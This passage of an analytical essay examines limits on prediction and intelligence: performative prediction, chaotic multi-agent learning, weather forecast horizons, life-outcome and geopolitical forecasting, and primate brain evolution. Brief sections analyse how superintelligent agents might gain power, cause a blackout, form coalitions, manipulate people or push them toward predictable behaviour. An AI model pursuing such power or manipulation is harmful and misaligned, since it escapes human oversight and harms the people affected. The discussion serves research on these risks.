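They describe three kinds of response, from people, institutions and other algorithms. People change their habits and skills. In one study they cite, habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, so a navigation system comes to serve people who depend on it more than its first users did. Institutions change their rules and prices. When car insurers set premiums from monitored driving, drivers may brake and accelerate differently, and the insurers then have to set prices for the changed behaviour. Other algorithms adapt too, or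 react to the same signal. If thousands of household devices switch on when electricity is cheap and off when its price spikes, their combined reaction can make demand swing more widely. These responses also take different amounts of time, since a developer can update a model in days while laws and customs take years to change.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a more capable system could also model other agents' responses. They argue that nobody has data on how the world reacts to a system that has never existed, but reactions to earlier systems are some guide. They also argue that there are too many joint possibilities to track, but this depends on how much the agents differ. Their other reason is that agents may react to the prediction itself, a problem economists have studied for decades.

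### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. A central bank may find that one measure of the money supply tracks inflation, but if it restricts that kind of money, banks and their customers switch to other kinds and the measure stops tracking inflation. Trivedi and colleagues explain that such a measure is a consequence of people's behaviour and not a cause of it, so the regularity disappears when people respond to the target.

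The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. Forecasters had estimated how people behave under existing policies and used those estimates to predict the effects of new ones. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour that was estimated. Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. If such stable features exist and an agent can learn them, other agents' adaptation makes the environment harder to model but not impossible.

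*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk that a borrower will default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). The model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the data that results from its deployment, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

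"Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. When ε reaches γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

A simple case shows how the number of systems enters. Suppose the sales of a product equal 10 plus 0.3 times the sum of the forecasts made by n identical systems, because shops stock and promote whatever the systems expect to sell. All the systems start with a forecast of 0, and after each round they retrain together by adopting the latest outcome as their next forecast. The forecast f then changes according to

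$$f_{t+1} = 10 + 0.3\,n f_t$$

and it can settle only at 10/(1 − 0.3n), where it equals the outcome it brings about.

| Number of systems | Effect of raising every forecast by 1 | Where the forecast settles | Rounds to get within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 100 | 44 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Never | Never |

With four systems, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, and they pass 1,000 in the 17th round. This fits the theorem. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1, and four systems that move together exceed it with a combined sensitivity of 1.2.

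With three systems, every forecast is eventually right, but 90 of the 100 units sold are due to the forecasts themselves. Forecasts can therefore be accurate and still greatly change what they predict. With four systems, sales run away, but an outside observer who knows the rule and doesn't share any forecasts can predict each outcome exactly by multiplying the last forecast by 1.2 and adding 10. The four systems fail because they retrain naively, and their world is no more complicated than it was with one system.

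It also matters whether the feedback is positive or negative. Drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a long delay there, so a higher forecast shortens the delay. Suppose the outcome is 10 minus 0.3 times the sum of four systems' forecasts. If each system retrains fully on the latest result, its forecasts go from 10 to −2 to 12.4 and keep swinging more widely. If the systems move only halfway towards each new result, their forecasts go from 5 to 4.5 to 4.55 and settle near there. Smaller updates remove this kind of instability, but in the sales example they would only slow the climb.

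### When learning settles down and when it does not

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) model hedge funds that all predict the same price. Each fund's forecast pushes the price the other way, and how strongly depends on the fund's capital. The funds adjust their models in steps, and the learning rate sets the step size. The paper proves that, for given amounts of capital and under some technical conditions, small enough learning rates lead all the funds to the stable forecast. But for any fixed learning rate there is a "carrying capacity", a level of total influence above which the system becomes chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start soon produce very different paths.

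In their simulation, a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05 produced chaos, while smaller learning rates returned the model to its stable value. Their equations suggest that this happens because the strength of each correction depends on the learning rate multiplied by one plus the total influence. Funds could therefore avoid chaos by lowering their learning rates as their combined capital grew, but a single fund has little reason to do so if its rivals keep theirs high.

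Piliouras and Yu studied a simple setting with one shared outcome, while Sanders and colleagues studied complicated games with random payoffs, whose players learn from experience. The players forget old results at a rate α and favour actions that have paid well with a strength β. When payoffs are uncorrelated and there are very many actions, learning reaches a unique resting point only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 16.5 for 101. So as the number of players grows, they must forget faster or respond less strongly to what they remember for learning to settle.

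Below the threshold, Sanders and colleagues mostly find chaos when one player's gains tend to be another's losses. When the players tend to gain together, the game instead has many resting points, and the starting position determines which one they reach. Random payoffs leave out the roads, prices and customs that organise most real interactions, so the result probably overstates how often ordinary life is chaotic. It is still a reason to expect that adding players with opposed interests will make a complicated game less stable.

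More intelligence does not always restore predictability. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) consider players who choose the best plan given their predictions but do not know one another's payoffs. They prove that in some games such players cannot learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When one player acts on a new prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change plans, making the prediction wrong. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) contains a broader theorem that no adjustment process meeting a few basic requirements leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. These results show that prediction or convergence can fail in some games, but neither establishes how common those games are.

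*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) shows that under mild assumptions, several competing learners can reach a stable equilibrium by repeated retraining. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) needs far fewer assumptions because it lets a learner choose at random among several models. Its theorem covers any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average error over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A random mixture of the models that such an algorithm produces is approximately stable, and becomes more stable the longer the algorithm runs. The result holds however the population responds, and it extends to many learners. A single stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable when feedback is strong.

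Stability in this sense can coexist with very poor prediction. Farina and Perdomo recall an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Full retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A learner that chooses with equal chance between one half and a number slightly above it is approximately stable, because no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting outcomes, but its forecasts are off by about one half every time. The theorem is a good reason to expect that many ordinary learning methods will avoid runaway feedback, but it doesn't imply that anyone will be able to predict what happens next.

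### Whether many comparable agents limit one another's power

These results lend some support to the argument that even superintelligent agents, each far more capable than a person, would be limited in what they could achieve if the world contained many of comparable ability. To steer the future, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, including how other agents will react, and agents of similar ability are the hardest to predict.

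Suppose a plan has five stages, and at each stage the planner has a 90 percent chance of anticipating each rival. If the rivals are independent and a single mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds 59 percent of the time against one rival, 21 percent against three and about 0.5 percent against ten, even though the planner's ability is the same in each case.

The limit may be weaker than it seems, because a single mistake need not be fatal. A good planner leaves room for error and revises its plan as events unfold. It can also gain power without much prediction, by acquiring so many resources that other agents' reactions hardly matter, or by offering them contracts that make their behaviour regular. Some goals also require less prediction than others. An agent that wants a particular government policy in ten years must anticipate thousands of reactions, but one that wants to cause a blackout may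 need to anticipate very few. The presence of many comparable agents would therefore constrain careful steering more than it would constrain destruction.

The argument also requires the agents to remain comparable and separate. A system that thinks and acts a thousand times faster than its rivals faces nearly stationary opponents, so the game becomes something like a decision process again. Agents that form a coalition can act as one large agent. People would not be among the comparable agents, so a balance of power between AI systems could leave the world as hard for them to understand as domination by one system would.

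In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of this kind, a virtual world where rational agents compete for computing power and can build more intelligent successors. Agents that want more computing power tend to obtain it and spread, so they soon make up most of the population, and computing power becomes scarce however much is available. Competition then pushes the survivors towards AIXI, the agent with the highest possible intelligence score Υ.

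The effect of extra computing power in this society depends on how it is used. If it speeds up all the agents and their surroundings equally, no agent notices the difference. If it adds more agents, each has the same computing power as before, so individual intelligence remains bounded, although a larger society may produce inventions faster. If it gives each individual more computing power, evolutionary pressure raises individual intelligence, but each agent also faces stronger competitors, as in the Red Queen race between investors.

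Hutter also points out that Υ has a maximum, so one agent's advantage over another shrinks as they all approach it. In a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny lead could still decide who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. The analogy is weak, as Hutter says, but it helps identify an assumption behind the claim that many agents limit one another's power, which is that small differences in ability have only small effects. This may not hold where a winner can use its first gains to secure the next.

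Hutter offers these as speculations. AIXI cannot represent another AIXI in the original theory, so "a society of AIXIs" was a research proposal rather than a solvable model. Hutter also suggests that such a society would look increasingly like noise from outside, because its members have reason to compress their information and perfectly compressed data look random. The agents would still have a great deal to learn from one another, but human observers would be able to use almost none of that information.

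### How AI systems could make the world simpler

The discussion so far concerns agents that differ, compete or overreact. AI systems could also make the world less varied, and there is a serious argument that they will.

Standard protocols reduce the number of relationships that agents have to learn. If 100 firms each deal with all the others in their own way, there are 4,950 pairs to work out. If they adopt one format for offers, payments and complaints, each firm has to learn only that format. Standards can also restrict behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues note that in markets of AI agents, the protocols for bidding, reputation and communication act as institutional constraints. They also describe digital institutions that could classify agents' conduct quickly enough to give everyone a common reference. A buyer who can rely on an enforced delivery contract does not need to model the seller's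 finances, moods and other customers.

Agents that share a model are also easier to predict. Ten unrelated agents with ten possible behaviours each have 10 billion combinations, but ten copies of one agent that are in the same situation and respond alike have only ten. Each copy can run its own model to help predict the others, as investors who use similar models can. An observer needs to learn what the copies have in common only once, but it must still know something about each one's circumstances, because copies with different instructions or information don't behave identically.

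People may become easier to predict as well. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies which found that language models produce homogeneous outputs, that human language shifts towards the models' patterns, and that automatic text suggestions reduced the variety of words writers used. They regard this homogenisation as a harm, and it may be one, but it also leaves less variation for an agent that has to model human writing.

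AI systems could also coordinate better than people. They can exchange more information and follow agreed procedures more consistently, and developers can choose learning methods that settle into stable behaviour. Sanders and colleagues found that learning settled at fixed points instead of becoming chaotic when players' interests were aligned. In the extreme case, Hutter suggests, a tightly regulated society might be better viewed as a single organism or collective mind. An outsider would then have only one agent to model, though a very capable one, and the society's members might give up privacy and freedom for that order.

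Finally, a forecaster can reduce its error by making the world more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose odds move towards the forecast. Suppose the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time without a forecast, and the forecast shifts that probability by a quarter of its own distance from 50 percent. A forecast of about 77 percent is stable, because it produces a true probability of 77 percent. But a forecast of 90 percent has the lowest average squared error. It raises the true probability only to 80 percent, yet it does better because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A system that took its own influence into account would therefore have an incentive to push people towards predictable behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it.

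### When each effect should win

Whether AI systems complicate or simplify the world for other agents should depend mainly on the following conditions.

| Condition | The world becomes harder to model if | The world becomes easier to model if |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | One agent's gain is another's loss, so it pays to be unpredictable | Agents gain by matching one another's choices |
| Variety | Many different systems interact and keep changing | Most agents are copies, and others can run the same model |
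| Feedback | The combined response is larger than the change that set it off | The response is smaller and fades |
| Speed of learning | Agents make large updates at the same moment | Agents make small or staggered updates |
| Rules | Secretly breaking a standard pays | Keeping to it pays, and others can check |

Poker-like dealings between rival firms meet most of the conditions in the middle column, while routing parcels between warehouses that share an owner meets most of those in the right column. Many cases are mixed. Copies of the same agent are the most important example because they reduce variety while strengthening feedback. Suppose 100 agents each misjudge demand by about one unit. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel and the total is typically off by about 10 units, but if the agents are identical and make the same error, the total is off by about 100.

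Even identical agents can behave chaotically. To prove their theorem, Piliouras and Yu let every fund start with the same model and learn at the same rate, so that a single number describes all the funds. That number still follows a chaotic path once the funds' total influence is large enough. Agents that are simple to describe can therefore still be hard to predict far ahead. A world full of copies would probably be easier to model on ordinary days, when the feedback is weak, but more prone to large joint errors when the shared model is wrong.

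Standards have a similar complication. A common format makes each agent easier to deal with, which may attract many more agents. If a firm switches from long negotiations with five suppliers to automated bidding among 500, each supplier takes less effort to understand, but there are a hundred times as many and their bids may respond to one another. The standard simplifies the firm's environment only if it limits how the suppliers can react as well as how they communicate.

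## Measurements of how far ahead anyone can predict

Theory cannot show how close people already come to the best possible forecast, so anyone who thinks the world limits the benefits of intelligence needs measurements. The natural one is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead someone can forecast a system before the forecast is no better than the long-run average. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature easily beats the average for the time of year, but a forecast for a particular day next summer hardly does.

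Lawrence argues, as Anderson did in 2010, that there is a cap on intelligence because prediction is difficult. Sotala points to the growing number of possibilities and to errors that accumulate over time. Because of these errors, many kinds of forecast need exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. Sotala replies that people may be far from such limits, and that the limits don't mean AI systems would take long to get from below the human level to above it.

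Sotala also attributes inaccuracy in long-range forecasts to uncertain data, an uncertain model and too little computing time. Better instruments can reduce the uncertainty in the data, and better methods or faster computers can reduce the other two problems. A bad forecast is evidence of a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict only if the error would remain after all these improvements.

### What chaos does to the horizon

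In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and to which nothing in the future would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that even an unlimited intellect could not do this. In a chaotic system, small errors in the description of the present grow exponentially. An exact description might still give an exact forecast, but an approximate description gives an approximate forecast only for a while. The horizon is roughly

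$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

where δ is the error in the initial measurement, Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold then adds about 20 days to the horizon, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Adding another 20 days takes another thousandfold cut.

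*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple system. The paper starts with 0.5, squares it and subtracts 1.9, then repeats this on the result once a second. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to only 74 seconds. These two results imply a λ of about 0.55 per second. With that value, the formula gives a horizon of about 153 seconds for a measurement accurate to the Planck length, the smallest distance that the paper considers measurable, and the paper's simulation gives 154.

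Heninger and Johnson add that an agent can't keep reducing δ forever. Instruments have finite precision, heat makes atoms jostle, and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the atomic scale that no intelligence can remove. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty can quickly grow to everyday scales. This is the best argument for a real limit on prediction, since it applies to any agent.

The formula limits forecasts, but an agent usually wants results, and it can get around the limit by changing any quantity in the formula. It can raise Δ, the error it can tolerate, by arranging its affairs so that errors do less harm. An airline does this when it buys next year's fuel at a fixed price instead of trying to forecast the price. An agent can also lower λ, the rate at which errors grow, by redesigning the system. A double pendulum is chaotic, but locking its middle joint turns it into an ordinary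 pendulum, which is easy to predict. Lowering λ can extend the horizon more than better measurement does. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one and errors double every two days, halving λ extends the horizon from 20 days to 40. Matching that through measurement would take another thousandfold gain in precision.

An agent can also compensate for a short prediction horizon by reacting quickly. In the same example, errors grow by only 41 percent in a day, so an agent that measures the system daily and nudges it back can keep it on course for years, although it could never have forecast that course a month ahead. This works well for a chemical reactor but poorly for a hurricane. The agent's corrections must be strong and precise enough, and nobody else can be pushing the system the other way.

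Some features of chaotic systems remain predictable. In the squaring example, the number always stays between −2 and 2, and a crude measurement is enough to establish that. Heninger and Johnson accept that forecasters can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But they also describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Knowing the long-run average of such a system would not help much.

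*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Part of its evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, which chose moves in 100 positions under different limits on how many board positions it could search. The paper checked whether each choice was among the three best moves found by a search of about 17 billion positions. A search of about 8 million positions was as likely to find one of those moves as a search of about a billion.

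The extra searching brought little because Stockfish's way of judging positions had reached its limit. The paper's standard of perfect play was Stockfish itself with more time, so the apparent ceiling applies to Stockfish and not necessarily to other programs. The paper also reports that AlphaZero, which judges positions differently and chooses moves with a neural network, had beaten Stockfish convincingly in a long match.

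### Weather

The best measurements come from weather forecasting, because forecasters make the same kinds of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right. Meteorologists often cite a two-week limit on forecasts, which goes back to 1966, when Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

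In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger scales. Suppose errors the size of a storm system take five days to ruin a forecast, errors half that size take two and a half days to grow to the size of a storm system, and each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total approaches ten days but never exceeds it, however small the first error is. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. The formula above therefore overestimates how far ahead anyone can predict, because λ rises as δ shrinks.

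Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, review later estimates of the limit, which are somewhat longer.

| What researchers examined | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Error growth in an early global model (1966) | About 14 days |
| Current forecasts with a tenth of the initial error (2019) | About 15 days outside the tropics and polar regions |
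| Nearly identical pairs of detailed simulations (2018–2020) | 17 days in the same regions, more than 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts from slightly different starts (2015) | Up to about 23 days |

All of these come from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how it changes. AI weather models are instead trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. They now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. If the two-week limit is only a weakness of the older models, a very different kind of model might predict further ahead.

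Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to look for starting conditions that would have produced more accurate forecasts. They began with the reconstructed weather for a given date, ran a forecast, and compared it with what had happened. They then worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data.

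The changes to the starting conditions cut the forecast error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers extended the process to 32 days. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful if its pattern of departures from normal has a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real pattern. By this standard, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern from the adjusted conditions stayed useful for 27.5 days.

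Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in reconstructed weather, so the instruments of the time could not have ruled out the better starting conditions or a vast number of worse ones. After the first few days, random errors in GraphCast double about once a day, growing about a thousandfold in ten days. Beyond 14 days, the adjustments became too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits.

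The adjusted starting conditions may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but much of the gain was probably specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim call their result an existence proof and say that finding such starting conditions in real time is an open question. The result weakens the claim that nothing could ever forecast large-scale weather beyond two weeks, but it does not make a 27-day forecast any more achievable, because nobody has proposed measurements that would identify the right starting conditions.

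AI weather models show no sign of the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim suggest that in the real atmosphere, too, small-scale errors may have little effect on large scales. If so, the limit on predicting large weather patterns is further ahead than meteorologists have thought.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, that the models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast events. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on records of this atmosphere that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times had no butterfly effect and forecast well. In networks trained on the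 complete records, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the simplified atmosphere, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Less information gave better forecasts because a network that has no data on the fast variables learns only their average effect. It therefore makes no errors about individual fast events that could grow over time. In the networks with the least complete data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

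The same trade-off appears in a working weather model. Pangu-Weather has four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew rapidly, somewhat like the real butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

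They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A physics-based model can't do this, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past and the reversed equations magnify small errors until the calculation fails. Yet a network trained on reconstructed weather produced useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days earlier. AI models have evidently learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, so slow error growth in such a model is poor evidence of slow error growth in the real atmosphere. This undermines the bolder conclusion more than the existence proof, because Vonich and Hakim checked their forecasts against real weather.

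AI weather models can learn to forecast from past data alone, using far less of it than earlier researchers argued was necessary. One estimate was 10³⁰ years of records. That was roughly right for a method that searches the archive for a day closely matching today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather changes, and they can apply what happened in one region to another.

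But the smoothing also weakens extremes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that AI models which give a single forecast tend to put weather systems in the right places but underestimate extreme wind and rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that AI models struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and they ask whether the missing small-scale physics partly explains this. A model can therefore have the best average score and still forecast poorly in extreme weather, when forecasts matter most.

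Errors in a weather forecast for next week still come largely from data and methods, and both are improving. For a particular day more than about three weeks ahead, most of the error probably comes from the atmosphere's inherent unpredictability. Within the old limit, AI has made forecasts somewhat better and reduced the computing they need. No forecast made without knowing the outcome has clearly succeeded beyond that limit.

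### Individual lives

No equation describes a person's life, so nobody can calculate how far ahead it can be predicted. Researchers can only collect as much data as possible, have many people try to predict what happens next, and measure how well the best of them do. Matthew Salganik and colleagues did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, with results published in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine.

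The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had trouble paying for necessities, whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams trained their models on the outcomes for half of the families. The organizers held back the rest, partly to score the final entries.

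They scored the entries by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best machine learning models did only slightly better than a simple regression that used four variables.

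Different methods tended to go wrong on the same families. A limit on how predictable the families' outcomes are could explain this, but so could the limited data. Every team used the same survey, and about 2,100 families are too few to reveal subtle patterns among 13,000 variables. The challenge shows that there was little more to extract from those records. A survey with different questions, or one of a million families, might have allowed much better predictions.

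Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find the causes of the errors, and reported the results in 2024. They separate error that would remain even with unlimited examples of the same kind of data from error that more examples would remove. The first kind includes error caused by events after the last survey. If a parent falls ill when a child is 12, the illness would appear in a record made at that age but not in one made at age nine. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

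Richer records improve predictions of some outcomes. Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, on the health and work records of about six million people in Denmark. It predicted which adults would die within four years considerably better than earlier methods. The result isn't directly comparable to those of the Fragile Families Challenge, because death in middle age often follows illnesses that are already in the records, while a change in school grades may have no such warning. Still, it suggests that some of the apparent randomness in small surveys comes from missing data.

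Some of the unpredictability may come from the brain itself. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and that nobody knows which behaviour dominates in the whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it could not always predict how someone would respond to what it showed or told them.

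This protection is probably weaker than it looks. An advertiser doesn't need to predict how one person will react to a message, because it can send two versions to a thousand people each and keep the one that sells more. A manipulator in a long conversation can adjust each message to the last reply. Chaos would prevent it from planning the whole conversation in advance, but people manipulate one another without being able to do that.

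### World events

Researchers have mostly measured how much forecasters of elections, wars and treaties differ from one another. The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. The organizers called the most accurate participants "superforecasters", and few of them were experts on the questions they answered.

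Sotala reports the results as Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On this scale, 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. In the contest's first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25, the same as someone who gave 65 percent to the correct answer every time. The other participants scored 0.37, equivalent to giving it 57 percent. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent. Easier questions may explain some of the superforecasters' improvement, but the first-year gap between the groups is a difference in skill, since both had access to the same public information.

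The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. If world events followed the horizon formula, and the ordinary forecasters began with an error one hundredth of the largest they could tolerate, they would have needed an initial error 10,000 times smaller to predict three times as far ahead. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information. Some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. So most of the ordinary forecasters' error at 100 days must have come from their methods. The typical person could have predicted much better, though the contest can't show how much better the best forecasters could have done.

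Sotala thinks AI systems could predict further ahead than people because people can keep so little in mind at once. Research suggests that experts imagining how a situation will develop can handle about three causes and six steps. An AI system could follow many more and investigate several in parallel. Teams of human forecasters who shared information did better than people working alone, which suggests that exploring more possibilities helps.

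Tetlock's earlier research on political experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they looked three to five years ahead. This could reflect a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict, or it could result from a lack of practice. Sotala cites research showing that people develop skilled judgment when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and chess players do. Someone who makes five-year political forecasts learns the results of only a handful in a career. AI systems can practise on thousands of past questions, provided the answers have not leaked into their training data.

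The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Its scale is half as long as the one above, so a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute estimated that if the models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 gap is weak evidence of how the best systems compare with people now.

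The argument about ceilings depends less on whether AI systems overtake people than on how much they improve afterwards. If their error scores keep falling well below those of the superforecasters, the best people were not close to the limit. If models of different designs and sizes all level off near the same score, the limit probably lies in the world or in the public information that all of them use. Giving some of the models private data, such as shipping records or satellite images, would help show which. The forecast horizon also matters, because a system could beat people on questions about next week simply by reading the news faster. Forecasts that people act on are harder to interpret, since they can change the outcome.

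Even a small lead over the best human forecasters could be valuable. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* expects machines to have only modest predictive ability, but it points out that a program that predicts share prices five seconds before its rivals can dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games.

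Repetition can make a small advantage in prediction reliable. An investor who is right 55 percent of the time loses 45 percent of even-money bets, but after 1,000 equal, independent bets has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing to come out ahead. This works only if there are many independent bets and rivals don't acquire the same skill. A government deciding whether to go to war makes only one bet, so a 55 percent chance of being right is only slightly better than a coin toss.

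## Evidence from the evolution of brains and human culture

Forecasting records are mainly evidence about the limit on payoff, because they show how well agents do with the abilities they already have. Testing the limit on growth requires records of intelligence developing. The two longest are the evolution of animal brains and the accumulation of human know-how.

Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group, not from better individual brains. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, "not habitat difficulty". Language then let people build on earlier generations' knowledge without having to rediscover it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could run a system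 of grain accounts without understanding its effect on the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe. Evans and colleagues see language models, which learn from what people have written, as the next step, and report that even a single reasoning model simulates debates between different points of view.

The evidence for their claim about primates is much weaker than the evidence for their claim about human culture.

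### Group size and the primate brain

The only source Evans and colleagues cite on primates is a 1998 article by Robin Dunbar, the British psychologist who developed the social brain hypothesis. Dunbar argued that primates need large brains mainly to manage their relationships. A monkey in a group of five has four relationships of its own and six among the others to follow. In a group of 50, it has 49 of its own and 1,176 among the others. It also has to form alliances and notice when another monkey is deceiving it.

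In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates. The measure was the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex, a part of the brain involved in memory and learning, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. If C is this ratio and N is the average group size, the line that fitted the data was

$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C$$

A genus with twice the neocortex ratio of another would therefore tend to live in groups about ten times as large. People have a ratio of about 4.1, which gives a group of 148. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the idea that a person can maintain about 150 relationships. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) puts the correlation between relative neocortex size and group size in primates at between 0.48 and 0.61, so group size would account for 23 to 37 percent of the variation in relative neocortex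 size.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used many more species and newer family trees. After the team allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that the project grew out of a contradiction between two earlier studies. One found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species whose males and females both have several mates, yet both teams took their results as support for the social brain hypothesis.

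Fruit could favour large brains in two ways. It grows in scattered patches at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take memory and skill. It also provides more energy than leaves, which helps an animal support a large brain. Only the first would mean that a difficult habitat required more intelligence. DeCasien says in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017) that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together, with diet mattering more for brain size.

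Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, allowed for the millions of years a brain may take to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 primate species, diet and mating system were both related to brain size. Together with group size, they explained 31 percent of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body size. Species that switched to eating leaves evolved smaller brains, perhaps because a gut that can digest leaves takes energy away from the brain. A doubling of group size went with a 2.7 percent decrease in brain size over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, an effect that came mainly from lemurs and their relatives.

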